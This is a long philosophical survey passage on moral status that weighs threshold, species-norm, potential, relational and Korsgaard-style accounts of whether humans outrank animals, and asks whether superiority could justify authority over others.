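The threshold is a bigger problem for Carter. To find out whether someone near 30 is entitled to this kind of respect, we have to examine her capacities closely, which the respect itself would forbid. His proposal may explain why people at 40 and 95 are equals, but it doesn't explain why a baby ranks above a pig. Babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities fall below the minimum, so the proposal doesn't protect them.

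The American philosopher Laurence Thomas raised a psychological difficulty in *Moral Equality and Natural Inferiority* (2005). He doubted that we can easily believe other people are naturally inferior to us and still respect them as our moral equals. The two beliefs are logically compatible, as Singer's use of Jefferson's remark about Newton shows. But a man who thinks women are naturally less intelligent may stop asking his wife's opinion and start deciding for her, while sincerely insisting that she is his equal.

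People do sometimes hold both beliefs. Many parents respect a child who will never read, and most of us know people cleverer than we are without feeling that we matter less. Thomas's worry is more convincing when the belief concerns a whole group, because the belief then gives people a reason to discount what any member of the group says, including her objections to it. This doesn't refute the claim that people with different capacities have equal status, but it helps explain why Carter's rule might be useful even to people who already believe in equality.

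### Judging a being by its kind

We could also base a being's status on what is normal for its kind. The philosopher Lawrence Johnson argued that if rationality makes the moral difference, we can't forbid researchers to take a brain-damaged baby's organs while allowing them to take a chimpanzee's. Schmidtz replies that a defender of human superiority can do this by distinguishing types from tokens. The human species is a type, and each individual human is a token of it. Rationality might give us a reason to respect humans as a type, even if not every human is rational. Schmidtz suggests that a researcher who knows chimpanzees have cognitive capacities that mice lack can likewise decide to use a mouse without comparing the individual animals.

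The researcher's decision makes sense partly because what is typical of a species is good evidence about an animal she hasn't tested. If she knew this chimpanzee had permanently lost consciousness and the mouse was healthy, that evidence would no longer support her choice. In Johnson's example we already know the baby is brain-damaged, so its species has to matter in itself, not merely as evidence.

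The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why belonging to the human species should give a baby the status that goes with rationality. Rationality may make the species important, but membership depends on things like her parents and her DNA, and she can belong without being rational.

McMahan illustrates the problem with imaginary Superchimps, chimpanzees with greatly enhanced minds. If they came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would change, and the ordinary ones would gain a higher status without changing themselves. The encyclopedia adds that if the Superchimps became a separate species, an impairment might leave one of them with exactly the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee. That Superchimp would have a much higher status than an ordinary chimpanzee, although the two would differ only in species.

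If status depended only on the norm of one's kind, the first Superchimp, a uniquely gifted chimpanzee, would have the status of an ordinary one. Defenders of the view usually avoid this by saying that a being can get a high status from either its own capacities or its kind. They then judge the gifted chimpanzee as an individual and the disabled human as a member of a group. This is generous to both, but it needs a justification beyond giving the results we want. People have often judged individuals by their group to hold them back, for example by barring a woman from studying medicine because women supposedly weren't suited to it.

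In 1983 Robert Nozick suggested that the importance of species might lie in some complex pattern that no short list of properties can capture. He thought the lack of a theory proved little, since few people had tried to develop one. Arneson replies that an antisemite could use the same defence, saying that the difference between Jews and others is real but too intricate to state.

### What a being could become or could have been

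A baby can usually grow into someone who reasons, and a pig can't. Many philosophers think this potential gives the baby a higher status. Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that potential sometimes does matter, since we give extra lessons to children who might become great musicians. But this argument doesn't give a higher status to a woman whose severe disability permanently prevents her from reasoning.

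In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), Kagan proposed that a being's status might depend partly on what it could have been. Suppose an accident in infancy left a woman with a mind like a pig's. Unlike the pig, she could have been a person in the philosophical sense. Kagan called beings like her modal persons and thought they might have a higher status than the pig, though a lower one than actual persons.

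This captures something about how we feel, because her life seems tragic and the pig's doesn't. But a tragedy can give us a reason to grieve without giving the victim a higher status. A losing candidate could have been president, but she has no more right to command the army than Feinberg's potential president does. The proposal's scope is also unclear. If the woman's disability came from her genes, perhaps she could not have been a person, because someone with very different genes might have been somebody else. And if scientists learned how to make Superpigs, it might then be true that every pig could have been one.

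Arneson's criticism of another of McMahan's proposals shows how an appeal to what someone could have been can end up ranking people. McMahan wanted to explain why a rhinoceros isn't unfortunate just because it can't read Tolstoy. He suggested that misfortune depends on how far a being's life falls short of the life that its highest capacities made possible. Arneson imagines three young adults. One is poor and has little intelligence or charm. Another is poor but intelligent and charming. The third is rich and was brilliant until an accident reduced her abilities to ordinary levels. She can still expect a good life, but she has fallen furthest short of her potential, so McMahan's account makes her the most unfortunate. Egalitarian justice might then require the other two to compensate her.

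Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, who wrote the encyclopedia's survey, propose that babies already have sophisticated capacities in an incomplete form. They compare a baby to a beginner slowly pressing piano keys, who is playing incompletely more than badly, as part of learning to play. When a baby takes turns smiling with a father who is bringing her up to reason, she is following a rule in the same incomplete way. They extend this to many people who will never reason fully, because a carer can sensibly treat reasoning as a standard when choosing what to teach them. A dog's owner can't, because a dog can flourish without reasoning.

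This has the advantage of basing status on something that the baby and the disabled person can do now. But Jaworska and Tannenbaum acknowledge that it may give them a higher status than a dog's without giving them full moral status. A critic could also raise the objection about species again, because the difference between a disabled person and a dog with a similar mind still depends on what it is for a human or a dog to flourish.

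### Looking to relationships

Francis and Norman think that Singer looked for the wrong sort of difference. He considered only properties that individuals have on their own, whereas they think that what matters is how humans are related to one another. They discuss four kinds of relationship:

- Humans communicate with one another and can justify their actions to one another. Babies begin to smile back at people within weeks.
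- They trade and work together, which requires them to treat one another as independent agents. We can cheat a trading partner, but we can't normally cheat a cow.
- They create political institutions, which in turn negotiate with one another.
- They belong to families.

Not every human has all of these relationships with every other, and some animals have a few of them with us. Francis and Norman mention a shepherd and his sheepdog, who may really work together. But they think these relationships join humans into a single community, and that this allows humans to give human interests more weight than similar animal interests.

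The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that accounts of this sort don't explain moral status, because under them a Martian with no relationship to a human baby would have no reason to spare it. Francis and Norman can accept this, because they claim only that human interests matter more *for human beings*. But then they are defending a form of loyalty, like that of a father who feeds his own child first, rather than a ranking.

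Another problem is which relationships count. If only actual relationships do, people could reduce the weight of others' interests by refusing to deal with them. American slaveholders could prevent the people they enslaved from trading on their own account, voting or legally marrying, and it would be absurd if this made those people's interests less important. Francis and Norman could say that such relationships were still possible. But if possible relationships count, status depends on the capacity to have them, and some humans have less of this capacity than some dogs.

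Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, rejects the search for a capacity. She was a vegetarian, but she thought Singer's arguments missed what is important about both humans and animals. We don't eat people who have died in car accidents, although they can no longer suffer and have no interest in staying alive. We hold a funeral for a two-day-old child but not for a puppy. Diamond thinks these practices are part of how we come to understand what a human being is, rather than a response to some capacity we have discovered in humans.

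She therefore separates *the differences* between humans and animals from *the difference* between them. If scientists find that chimpanzees can learn signs or that dolphins are cleverer than we thought, the differences are smaller than we believed. But people formed the idea of the difference while knowing how similar humans and animals are, so she doesn't expect these discoveries to refute it.

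Diamond sees that this might seem to justify slavery, since children in a slave society learn what masters and slaves are by watching how people treat them. She answers that even slaveholders recognise slaves as human in many ways. A hard-headed slaveholder might think a neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but would think him mad for freeing his cows. On her account, slavery denies people part of what normally goes with recognising them as human, so a slave society's own practices give grounds for criticising it.

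This describes many slave societies well, but the answer works only if the slaveholders kept some of the right responses. If a society had none of them, its practices would provide no grounds for objecting to slavery, which would surely still be wrong. The deathbed example is also a problem for anyone defending animals. Most people today would think it mad to free cows, but that is evidence about our practices, not about what we owe to cows.

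Diamond thinks that we can also see animals as fellow creatures, who share our mortality and have lives of their own, and that this can make us uncomfortable about what we do to them. She admits that this won't persuade someone who doesn't respond this way. But the difference she describes is not a measure on which humans score higher than pigs, and she doesn't conclude from it that humans have a right to rule animals or may treat them as they like.

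### Whether every threshold is arbitrary

Even if we had a good reason to ignore differences above a threshold, we would still need a reason to set it at 30 rather than 29 or 31. Philosophers often reply that the threshold is vague but not arbitrary. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but some people clearly are tall and others clearly aren't. Arneson allows for this by imagining a very thick line, with clear cases on either side and beings of uncertain status in between.

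*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that making the threshold vague doesn't stop it being arbitrary. Suppose moral status is unclear for anyone whose capacity is between 25 and 35 on some scale. Someone at 36 then clearly has full status and someone at 35 doesn't clearly have it, so we need a reason for drawing the boundary there. The paper also considers thresholds that aren't arbitrary. Water freezes at a particular temperature because of its physical properties, and a student passes an exam at a particular mark because the examiners chose it. But no law of nature sets the threshold for moral status, and we can't set it by convention, because people could then exclude anyone they wanted to.

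Kagan has suggested avoiding a sharp cut-off by giving some protection to any being with any autonomy, and stronger rights to those with more. But according to the paper, we would still need to say when a being's simpler abilities amount to any autonomy at all.

Its own proposal is to keep a threshold but make less depend on it. Two beings close to the threshold on opposite sides should differ only moderately in status. A large difference has to come mainly from how far apart they are. The table shows what this means for the chimpanzee and the three people, using invented figures for how much their interests count:

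| Score | Weight rises with the score | Large step at 30, then level | Moderate step at 30, then level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee, 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Person, 40 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Person, 70 | 70 | 100 | 40 |
| Person, 95 | 95 | 100 | 40 |

A large step makes people equal and places them far above the chimpanzee, but nobody can justify where it falls. A moderate step keeps people equal, but their interests count only about 1.4 times as much as the chimpanzee's. If the weight rises with the score, some people count far more than the chimpanzee, but also more than other people. The paper concludes that we can't consistently hold both that persons are equal and that they are greatly superior to all other animals. It recommends giving up the claim of great superiority, since hardly anyone wants to give up equality.

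This seems right if there are beings close to the threshold on both sides. The paper's example places a dolphin just below it and a three-year-old child just above. If no actual being scored between 15 and 60, it would hardly matter where in that gap we drew the line, and a large difference in status between the two groups would reflect a large difference in capacity. So the argument depends partly on the same overlap between humans and other animals that Singer pointed out. But even with a wide gap, we would have to explain why a person who scores 95 has no higher status than a person who scores 60.

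According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, no existing account fully explains how babies and people with cognitive disabilities can have full moral status while most animals don't. This doesn't show that these people lack full status, since someone can reasonably be more certain that experimenting on a disabled child would be terrible than she is of any theory about why. But she can't then use the unexplained difference in status as independent evidence that pigs rank below the child.

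Arneson thinks the problem gives some support to utilitarianism, which weighs equal interests equally and so needs no account of who has full status. But if a richer mental life gives people richer interests, a creative genius may have weightier interests than the rest of us, just as we may have weightier interests than a baboon. A utilitarian who counts only the amount of pleasure and pain can avoid this, but then has to give a rat's toothache the same weight as an equally painful toothache in a child.

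## Is there a common scale for ranking different kinds of being?

Weighing a rat's toothache against a child's requires a scale for pain, but ranking the rat below the child requires a scale for the creatures themselves. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard argues that ranking creatures this way makes almost no sense, because calling one creature more important than another leaves out to whom it is more important. She isn't claiming that a pig is exactly as important as a woman.

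### Important to whom?

Korsgaard holds that value is tethered, by which she means that whatever is important is important to some creature, and whatever is good is good for some creature. A drought is bad for a farmer, her cattle and the frogs in her pond. On a lifeless planet a drought isn't bad, because there is nobody for it to be bad for. Her argument against ranking goes roughly like this:

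1. Nothing is important unless it is important to some creature.
2. So if humans are more important than pigs, they are more important to someone.
3. Being more important to some creatures and not to others doesn't make humans more important absolutely.
4. To be more important absolutely, humans would have to be more important from every point of view, including the pigs'.
5. We have no good reason to think that human good matters more than pigs' good from the pigs' own point of view.
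6. So we have no good reason to think that humans are more important absolutely.

We are more important to ourselves, and our friends are more important to us than strangers are, but most people who favour their friends don't believe their friends are worth more than everyone else. The universe doesn't provide a ranking either, since it doesn't care about anything, and Bernard Williams rejected the idea that humans have cosmic importance. When the philosopher Linda Zagzebski asked Korsgaard whether it would make a difference if humans were more important to God, Korsgaard replied that this by itself would only give us a third party who cared more about one kind of creature. Somebody would still have to explain why God's preference made us more important absolutely.

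Korsgaard thinks something could be good absolutely, and not just good for you or for me, if it were good from everyone's point of view. This leaves a way to reject step 5 of her argument. Suppose that human good is the purpose of the world and that everything else strives towards it. A pig would then achieve its own highest good by becoming our food, and human good might come first even for pigs. Korsgaard thinks only a teleology of this kind, a theory on which the world has a purpose, could make the ranking coherent. She regards the belief in human superiority as left over from a religious picture that many people who hold the belief have given up. Someone who still accepts that picture can reject step 5, but has to defend a view that pigs' behaviour doesn't support.

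Others would reject step 1. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if nobody ever saw either of them. If he was right, something can be good without being good for any creature. A defender of a ranking would then not have to answer the question "more important to whom?", but would still need another argument to show that humans have more of this value than pigs.

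Korsgaard defends step 1 with an account of how value began. A whetstone is good for a knife because it keeps the knife able to cut, and rain is good for a fern because it keeps the fern alive. Neither the knife nor the fern has a point of view. An animal stays alive partly by perceiving some things as attractive and others as frightening. A hungry pig is drawn to acorns, and eating them becomes something it pursues for its own sake. Korsgaard thinks the kind of value that matters morally came into the world with creatures like this.

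She anticipates the objection that she relies on teleology herself. She borrows from Aristotle the idea that an organism's function is to maintain itself, but evolution gives organisms no purposes, and most animals' bodies wear out even if nothing eats them. She answers that things have functions from a point of view. Cutting is a knife's function for people who have things to cut. Similarly, a conscious animal identifies with the self that feels and acts, not with its genes, so ageing can be bad for the animal even if it benefits the species. This answer is reasonable, but it makes her account depend much more on consciousness than on Aristotle.

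### No adding across creatures

Korsgaard accepts that if value is tethered, we can't add up goods that belong to different creatures, or say which of two outcomes is better when the goods in them go to different creatures. Suppose a vet has enough medicine to save either one very sick pig or five others that each need less. Most people would say that saving the five is the better outcome. On Korsgaard's view we can't say this, because each pig's survival is good for that pig, and there is no creature for whom the five survivals together are good. The only changes we can make in the name of the good, she concludes, are those that benefit someone without making anyone worse off.

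The American philosopher Jeff Sebo, reviewing *Fellow Creatures*, doubts that this follows. We could say that each pig's pleasure is good for that pig, and that the total is good because its parts are. Or we could say that value depends on the people who value things, and they might value the total even though no single animal enjoys it.

Korsgaard (2011), in *Natural goodness, rightness, and the intersubjectivity of reason*, had already defended her objections to aggregation against David Cummiskey, who thinks Kant's ethics supports judging actions by their results. Her position has some intuitive appeal. Five people's heights may add up to nine metres, but nobody is nine metres tall. Sebo could accept this and point out that the five people still exist. If step 1 requires only that every good belongs to someone, a total of such goods meets that requirement. Korsgaard needs the stronger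 claim that the total itself must be good for someone, and a person could believe that value is tethered without accepting that claim.

Sebo also complains that Korsgaard gives us no way to resolve conflicts. She advises us to avoid them where we can and to accept that we can't always do everything we should. The vet can't avoid her conflict, though. She might draw lots or treat the pig with the most to lose, but Korsgaard's theory of the good gives her no basis for choosing between these options.

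Andrew Chignell raises a different problem in his review of *Fellow Creatures*. Korsgaard admits that what is good for a creature becomes good absolutely only if a rational being treats it as something everyone has reason to respect. Chignell thinks this gives her opponents an answer to her argument that we can't consistently value ourselves and not other animals. They can reply that the distinction isn't arbitrary, because humans, unlike pigs, can make what is good for them good absolutely. If this power is what gives a being its full standing, then only rational beings have that standing, as Kant held.

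Chignell may be right that the opponent can consistently exclude pigs. But the power to confer value doesn't obviously make a being's own good more valuable. Judges can award damages and most people can't, but a judge who breaks her arm isn't entitled to more compensation than anyone else with the same injury.

### Why we might still save the woman

Nearly everyone would save a woman from a fire before saving a mouse, which may seem strange if no creature is more important than another. Korsgaard explains this by saying that having a self is a matter of degree, and that something can be good or bad for a creature only to the extent that the creature is unified.

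Korsgaard doesn't think the unity of a self over time requires memory of particular events. A dog whose owner often beats it becomes fearful or aggressive even if it can't recall a single beating. Animals also make friends, acquire tastes and learn their way around, so what happens to them changes how they later experience the world. The more this is true, the more sense it makes to say that an animal has a good or bad life and not just a series of good or bad moments. A creature with hardly any continuing self would have less to lose by dying. McMahan explains the badness of death in a similar way, but Korsgaard gives more credit to animals that don't plan ahead because of the connections she counts.

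Korsgaard is less sure about pain. If an animal's experiences were disconnected, a pain might be less bad for it because the pain would affect nothing else. But an animal may suffer more than we would because it doesn't know the pain will soon be over. In a note, she says she is ambivalent even about the general conclusion that things matter less to creatures with less unified selves.

This explanation is in some tension with Korsgaard's refusal to compare outcomes that affect different creatures. If we can't say which of two such outcomes is better, we can't say that the woman's death would be a worse outcome than the mouse's. Korsgaard might reply that the woman's death matters more to the woman than the mouse's death matters to the mouse, and that this gives the woman a stronger claim on the rescuer. A nurse does something similar when she treats the patient in the worst pain first without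 adding different patients' pain together.

But the nurse does have to compare the patients' pain. Korsgaard likewise needs a way to compare how much things matter *to* different creatures, even though she rejects a scale for how much the creatures themselves matter. She says only that her explanation might have practical consequences *if* we can get from tethered values to absolute ones.

### Reason and the cheetah's speed

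In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, Paul Taylor (1981) argued against a ranking on different grounds. His theory has the same structure as an ethics of respect for persons but covers all living things. He thought that people would find belief in human superiority unreasonable if they saw themselves as members of the earth's community of life, dependent on other species and surrounded by organisms that each pursue their own good.

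People usually rank humans above other beings because humans can reason, make moral judgements and create art. Taylor thought this begged the question. As Schmidtz reports, he considered human rationality to be on a par with a cheetah's speed, since each is needed for that species' way of life. If we choose reason as the standard, we will come first, but only because we have picked what we are good at. A ranking by speed would be absurd, and Taylor thought a ranking by reason was no less partisan.

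In *Are Humans Superior to Animals and Plants?* (1984), Taylor considered a more neutral standard from the philosopher Louis Lombardi, who argued that a being with a wider range of capacities has more inherent worth. This would rank humans above animals and animals above plants. Taylor agreed that humans have the wider range but saw no reason why this should give them more worth. He thought an organism has worth because its capacities work together in pursuit of its own good. A fern's capacities do this as much as a human's, so he concluded that this kind of worth can't come in degrees.

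Taylor had trouble sticking to this equality. Anderson (1993), in *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, points out that Taylor's principles would let people destroy a prairie dog town to build a library if they had no better place for it. Schmidtz's example of the soldier who kills in self-defence doesn't help Taylor, because building a library isn't self-defence. Taylor justifies such projects by their contribution to civilisation, so he seems to recognise values besides the worth that all organisms share. If he does, beings might differ in how many of these values their lives can contain.

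### Mill's judges

One way to avoid choosing a standard just because it suits humans would be to find a judge who knows both sides. Mill proposed this in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He held that one pleasure is better than another if almost everyone who has experienced both strongly prefers it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. Mill thought that people who know the pleasures of both mind and body prefer a life that includes those of the mind, even if it brings more discontent. He concluded that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, and that if the pig disagrees, it is because it knows only its own side.

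We have experienced only human pleasures. A philosopher has enjoyed food and warm sunshine, but as a human. She has never found a truffle underground by its smell, and has no idea how good that is for a pig. She can compare human intellectual pleasures with human bodily ones, but she can't compare either with a pig's pleasures.

Mill also admitted that some people who know both kinds of pleasure settle for the bodily kind. He thought they had lost their capacity for the other kind, which dies easily without use. He may have been right about some of them, but if we disqualify judges for choosing bodily pleasure, the agreement of the remaining judges proves very little.

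Even a perfect judge might not help, because what is good for a being may depend on its nature. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard argues that music and science aren't good for animals who can't appreciate them, so those animals' lives aren't worse without them. We might ask whether a dog would be better off if he became able to enjoy Bach, but according to Sebo's review, Korsgaard thinks that a dog who changed so much that a human life was better for him would no longer be the same individual. She does allow us to compare lives by the goods that both creatures need, such as food and water, so we can say that a starving dog is worse off in that respect than a well-fed woman.

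Mill's test works better for comparing two periods of one person's life than for comparing different kinds of being, because nobody has lived both as a pig and as a philosopher. Someone who learned to read at forty can tell us whether her life is richer for it, since she has lived both ways and the change was good or bad for her.

### All the pig's capacities and more

Anderson thinks we can keep Mill's conclusion without asking anyone to compare the quality of pleasures. He borrows a classification from Aristotle:

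| Goods | Who has them |
|---|---|
| Nutrition, growth and health | All living things |
| Perception, satisfied desires and bodily pleasure | Humans and many other animals |
| Practical reason, knowledge, appreciation of beauty and moral virtue | Humans, and perhaps some other animals |

If Socrates can have every good that is open to a pig and some others besides, we can call his form of life superior without deciding whether knowledge is better than bodily pleasure. Similarly, we can tell that a basket of bread, milk and cheese is worth more than a basket of the same bread and milk without knowing the prices, as long as the cheese is worth something. Anderson calls Socrates "the Swine-Plus". By the same reasoning, a pig's form of life is superior to a fern's, because a pig can have every good that is open to a fern and some others besides.

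This avoids Taylor's objection about the cheetah, because we aren't preferring reason to speed. Schmidtz also argues against Taylor that if it is arbitrary to value only what humans have, it is just as arbitrary to value only what all living things have in common. Being alive may give every organism some moral standing, but that doesn't mean they all have the same standing, since some may have other important properties too. Schmidtz adds that a chimpanzee is slower than a cheetah only by degree, but differs in kind from a tree because it feels and the tree doesn't.

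The argument is persuasive about trees, but it is less clear that humans have all of a pig's capacities. We do if we describe those capacities broadly, as perception and pleasure, but on a more precise description, a pig can smell things that we can't, and an eagle can see a mouse from farther away than we can. Each being then has a capacity the other lacks, so we can't rank them without asking again which capacities are worth more.

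Anderson sees a version of this problem. If every capacity counted, a flying fish would rank above a herring, and a human who could fly would rank above the rest of us. He answers that only some capacities correspond to a good, and that flying isn't one of them for humans. But he doesn't fully explain which ones do. He relies partly on biology and partly on what we know about our own goods, so Taylor will suspect that humans are again choosing the standard. Many pairs of animals, such as an octopus and a crow, would also remain unranked however we described their capacities, because each can do things the other can't.

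Anderson's kind of superiority is also fairly modest. He means that a life with more kinds of good in it is better, other things being equal. He thinks a healthy pig might be better off than a Socrates in terrible pain with a failing mind. He also thinks his view is compatible with giving similar interests equal weight, so a prairie dog's interests can sometimes outweigh a human's. Someone who accepted all of this would have a reason to say that humans have more to lose, but no reason to discount other beings' losses.

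### Kinds that may not compare

Schmidtz points out that rejecting human superiority doesn't require calling all species equal, though people who reject it often assume it does. Even if we accept Taylor's premises and agree that we aren't superior, we might be inferior, or we might have a different kind of value, so that we and other species "do not compare". He thinks that if species were comparable, it would be quite a fluke for them all to be equal.

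One way to tell whether two things are equal or not comparable is to add a little to one of them. If two bags of flour weigh the same, adding a spoonful to one makes it heavier. Suppose a woman and a dolphin rank equally because of what each can do. If the dolphin then learned to recognise one more whistle, it should outrank her, which seems absurd. One explanation is that they were never on the same scale. A defender of equality could instead say that small differences above some threshold don't affect status, though this brings back the problem of justifying the threshold.

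If different kinds of being can't be compared, nobody can justifiably call pigs either lesser beings or our equals, and a rescuer at a fire would have no guidance from rank. But it may still be possible to compare what happens to them. A carpenter with a crushed hand needs a doctor more urgently than a poet with a cold, whether or not poets are better than carpenters.

Schmidtz thinks some species can be ranked against each other. He thinks the claim that mice are the moral equals of chimpanzees is insupportable, and that it is disrespectful to dolphins to give them no more regard than tuna. But he also suspects that it is beneath us to worry about how species rank, even if we rank them as equals.

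### Kagan's case for the hierarchy view

Kagan thinks we can and should rank beings by status. He argues against unitarianism, the view that all beings with moral status have it equally. A unitarian can still save a person before a mouse because the person has more to lose. According to Sebo's review of Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan accepts this but thinks it isn't enough.

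One of Kagan's arguments is about distribution. Many people believe that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. To use invented figures, suppose that a struggling person's life contains 40 units of well-being and a contented mouse's contains 5, which is as good as a mouse's life gets. We can give one extra unit to either. If they have the same status and the worse off come first, the mouse should get it. Kagan finds this implausible and concludes that a mouse has a weaker claim to benefits than a person does.

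A unitarian could accept the result or stop giving priority to the worse off. She could also try to revise the principle, perhaps by asking how well each being is doing for its kind, so that the mouse no longer counts as badly off. Kagan replies that any such revision will either have implausible consequences for people or make the weight of an interest depend on whose it is, as the hierarchy view does.

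Kagan's other main argument is that rights grow stronger with status. Most people think we may not kill one person to save another. If a fish had an equally strong right to life, we couldn't kill a fish to save a person either. A unitarian might say that the fish's right gives way because the person has so much more at stake. But a twenty-year-old also has far more at stake than a ninety-year-old, and we don't let people kill the older person to save the younger one.

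In his view, a being's status depends on its capacity for well-being, its agency, its potential and what it could have been. These all vary from person to person, so he has to explain why people don't differ in status too. He proposes that morality has to suit our limited minds. We couldn't cope with thousands of levels of status, so there should be only five or six, with all ordinary people on the same one. This gives people equal status, but for a disappointing reason, since it suggests that we might have to rank people if we were better at keeping track of small differences.

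Sebo accepts much of Kagan's analysis of what the two views imply but distrusts the intuitions he uses to choose between them. We notice happiness and autonomy more easily in humans, and when an animal seems to have little of either, we tend to attribute this to its nature rather than its captivity. We also know that we would have to change almost everything about how we live if animals had a higher status. Kagan could correct for this by rounding his estimates up, but Sebo replies that the same bias will affect how far we round them. He also suspects that some of our reasons for favouring humans have nothing to do with status. For example, we usually know more about how to help humans and can do it more easily.

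This weakens Kagan's evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong. Sebo would rather rely on general principles such as equal consideration, but much of the support for that principle also comes from judgements about particular cases, mostly involving people. The argument from distribution also doesn't depend entirely on a low opinion of mice, since we may hesitate to give the mouse priority because it already has everything a mouse could want. That hesitation might be a problem for the rule about the worse off, which people devised with human lives in mind. Sebo similarly suggests that thinking about animals might lead us to revise our views about humans.

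### Feeling less and counting less

People often say that a mouse's pain matters less than a person's without saying whether they mean that the mouse feels less or that its feelings count for less. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a mouse and a person each suffer 10 units of pain. A unitarian counts the pains equally. On a simple version of the hierarchy view, we multiply each pain by its owner's status, so if a mouse has a status of 0.1, its pain counts for 1. If instead a mouse can feel at most 2 units of pain and we don't discount them, its worst pain counts for 2.

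| Assumption | Pain the mouse feels | Status factor | Weight of the mouse's pain | Mice needed to equal one person's 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pain, equal status | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Equal pain, lower status | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Less pain, equal status | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Less pain, lower status | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 |

The last column assumes that we can add pains together, which Korsgaard denies.

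If scientists discovered that mice can feel 6 units of pain, someone who had capped their pain at 2 would have to raise the cap. She could keep the same status factor, because that is a moral judgement about how much a unit of a mouse's pain counts. The cap and the status factor also affect mild pains differently. If a person has a headache of 2 units and a mouse is in 2 units of pain, the mouse's pain counts as much as the headache, provided they differ only in how much they can feel. With a status factor of 0.1, it counts a tenth as much.

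Weighing a being's pain by both its capacity for well-being and its moral status may count the same fact twice. Kagan makes the capacity for well-being one of the grounds of status, so a mouse's smaller capacity would reduce both the amount of pain at stake and the weight of each unit. He may think both reductions are right, but the second needs its own justification.

Some researchers have tried to estimate how much different animals can feel. A being's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can experience. In 2023 a team led by the American philosopher Bob Fischer published estimates for eleven farmed species, taking the human range as 1. They assumed that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain. They then reviewed the evidence for some ninety traits that might indicate how intensely an animal feels, such as behaviour that resembles anxiety, and combined several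 models of how these traits could be related to intensity. Some of their results were:

| Animal | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Middle estimate | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.03 | 1.15 |

The estimates are so uncertain that the high one for pigs is about two hundred times the low one, and shrimps might feel nothing or feel more intensely than we do. More research on pigs would only partly narrow the range, because nobody knows how traits like these are related to the intensity of a feeling. A different list of traits or a different set of models could produce quite different figures. Fischer's team described the estimates as placeholders. Korsgaard would reject the starting point of these estimates, since she thinks an animal's good consists in functioning well and pleasure is only part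 of it.

The figures are estimates of what animals can feel, not of their status. If the middle estimate for pigs is right, the worst pain a pig can feel is about half as bad as the worst a human can feel. That wouldn't justify giving every pain a pig feels half the weight of a human's. If a burn hurts a pig as much as it hurts a human, the pig's smaller range is no reason to treat its burn as less important.

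## Would a higher being be entitled to rule a lower one?

Even if a fair scale ranked the woman above the pig, we would still need Warren's fourth step, that a morally superior being may subordinate an inferior one, to conclude that she may rule the pig. Schmidtz agrees with Anderson that claims of superiority "do not easily translate into justifications of domination", although neither thinks all species are equal. But the step isn't absurd, because we let some people decide for others who know less or reason less well.

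### Authority as a service

A parent sends a child to bed, a guardian manages the savings of a man with dementia, and a harbour pilot tells a ship's captain where to steer. Each has authority partly because they are superior in some way to the person they direct.

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is based on reasons that the governed person already has. The first condition, as *The Service Conception* explains, is that she would conform better to those reasons by letting the other's commands guide her. For example, a ship's captain already has a reason to keep off the rocks, and does better by following a pilot who knows where they are. Raz's second condition is that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. A matchmaker might choose a better husband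 for a woman than she would, but that doesn't entitle him to choose for her.

On this account, the pilot's authority doesn't depend on his rank. He may be less intelligent than the captain and a worse person, and he has no authority over how the captain votes. He also has no authority to choose a wharf because his brother owns it, since he would then be acting on his own reasons and not the captain's.

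Raz's condition doesn't quite fit small children, who often can't follow a command as a reason. But a similar idea explains the power that adults have over them:

| Who decides for whom | What justifies the power | What ends it | What it doesn't allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent for child | The child can't yet look after herself | The child grows up | Hiring the child out for profit |
| Guardian for ward | The ward can't manage his affairs | The ward recovers, or a court removes the guardian | Spending the ward's savings on a holiday |
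| Pilot for captain | The pilot knows the harbour | The ship reaches open water | Steering to suit the pilot's family |

A higher being could have this kind of authority over us. If aliens understood disease far better than we do, we might have good reason to follow their instructions in an epidemic. But their authority would come from their knowledge, cover only what they knew about, and exist for our benefit, and it wouldn't include a right to use us.

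A farmer acts somewhat like a guardian when he fences a pig away from a busy road, but not when he sends her to slaughter. Children owe their lives to their parents, and this doesn't entitle the parents to use them, so the farmer can't justify the slaughter as a fair exchange for the life the farm gave her.

Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that a father rules his children for their good, while a master rules a slave mainly for his own advantage and looks after him because a dead slave is no use. Sepúlveda was less candid when he argued that conquest would benefit the conquered. One way to test such a claim is to ask whether the rulers would give up their power if it stopped helping the people they ruled, and Spaniards who lived off Indian labour had little reason to do so.

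### The kind master

Even if a sufficiently wise and kind ruler could avoid these objections, he might still dominate his subjects. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that domination lies in having unchecked power over someone, whether or not one ever uses it. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, illustrates this with a slave-owner who never interferes with his slave. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, the slave is free. Pettit thinks she isn't, because her master could interfere whenever he liked. She has to watch his moods and stay on good terms with him because she depends on his goodwill.

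Interference without domination is also possible. A government can tax a woman whether or not she agrees, but she can challenge the bill in court and vote against the government. Those who tax her have to take her interests into account and answer to her if they don't.

A ruler's superior mind doesn't remove the problem of unaccountable power. A wise master may make better decisions than a foolish one, but his slave is no more able to hold him to account.

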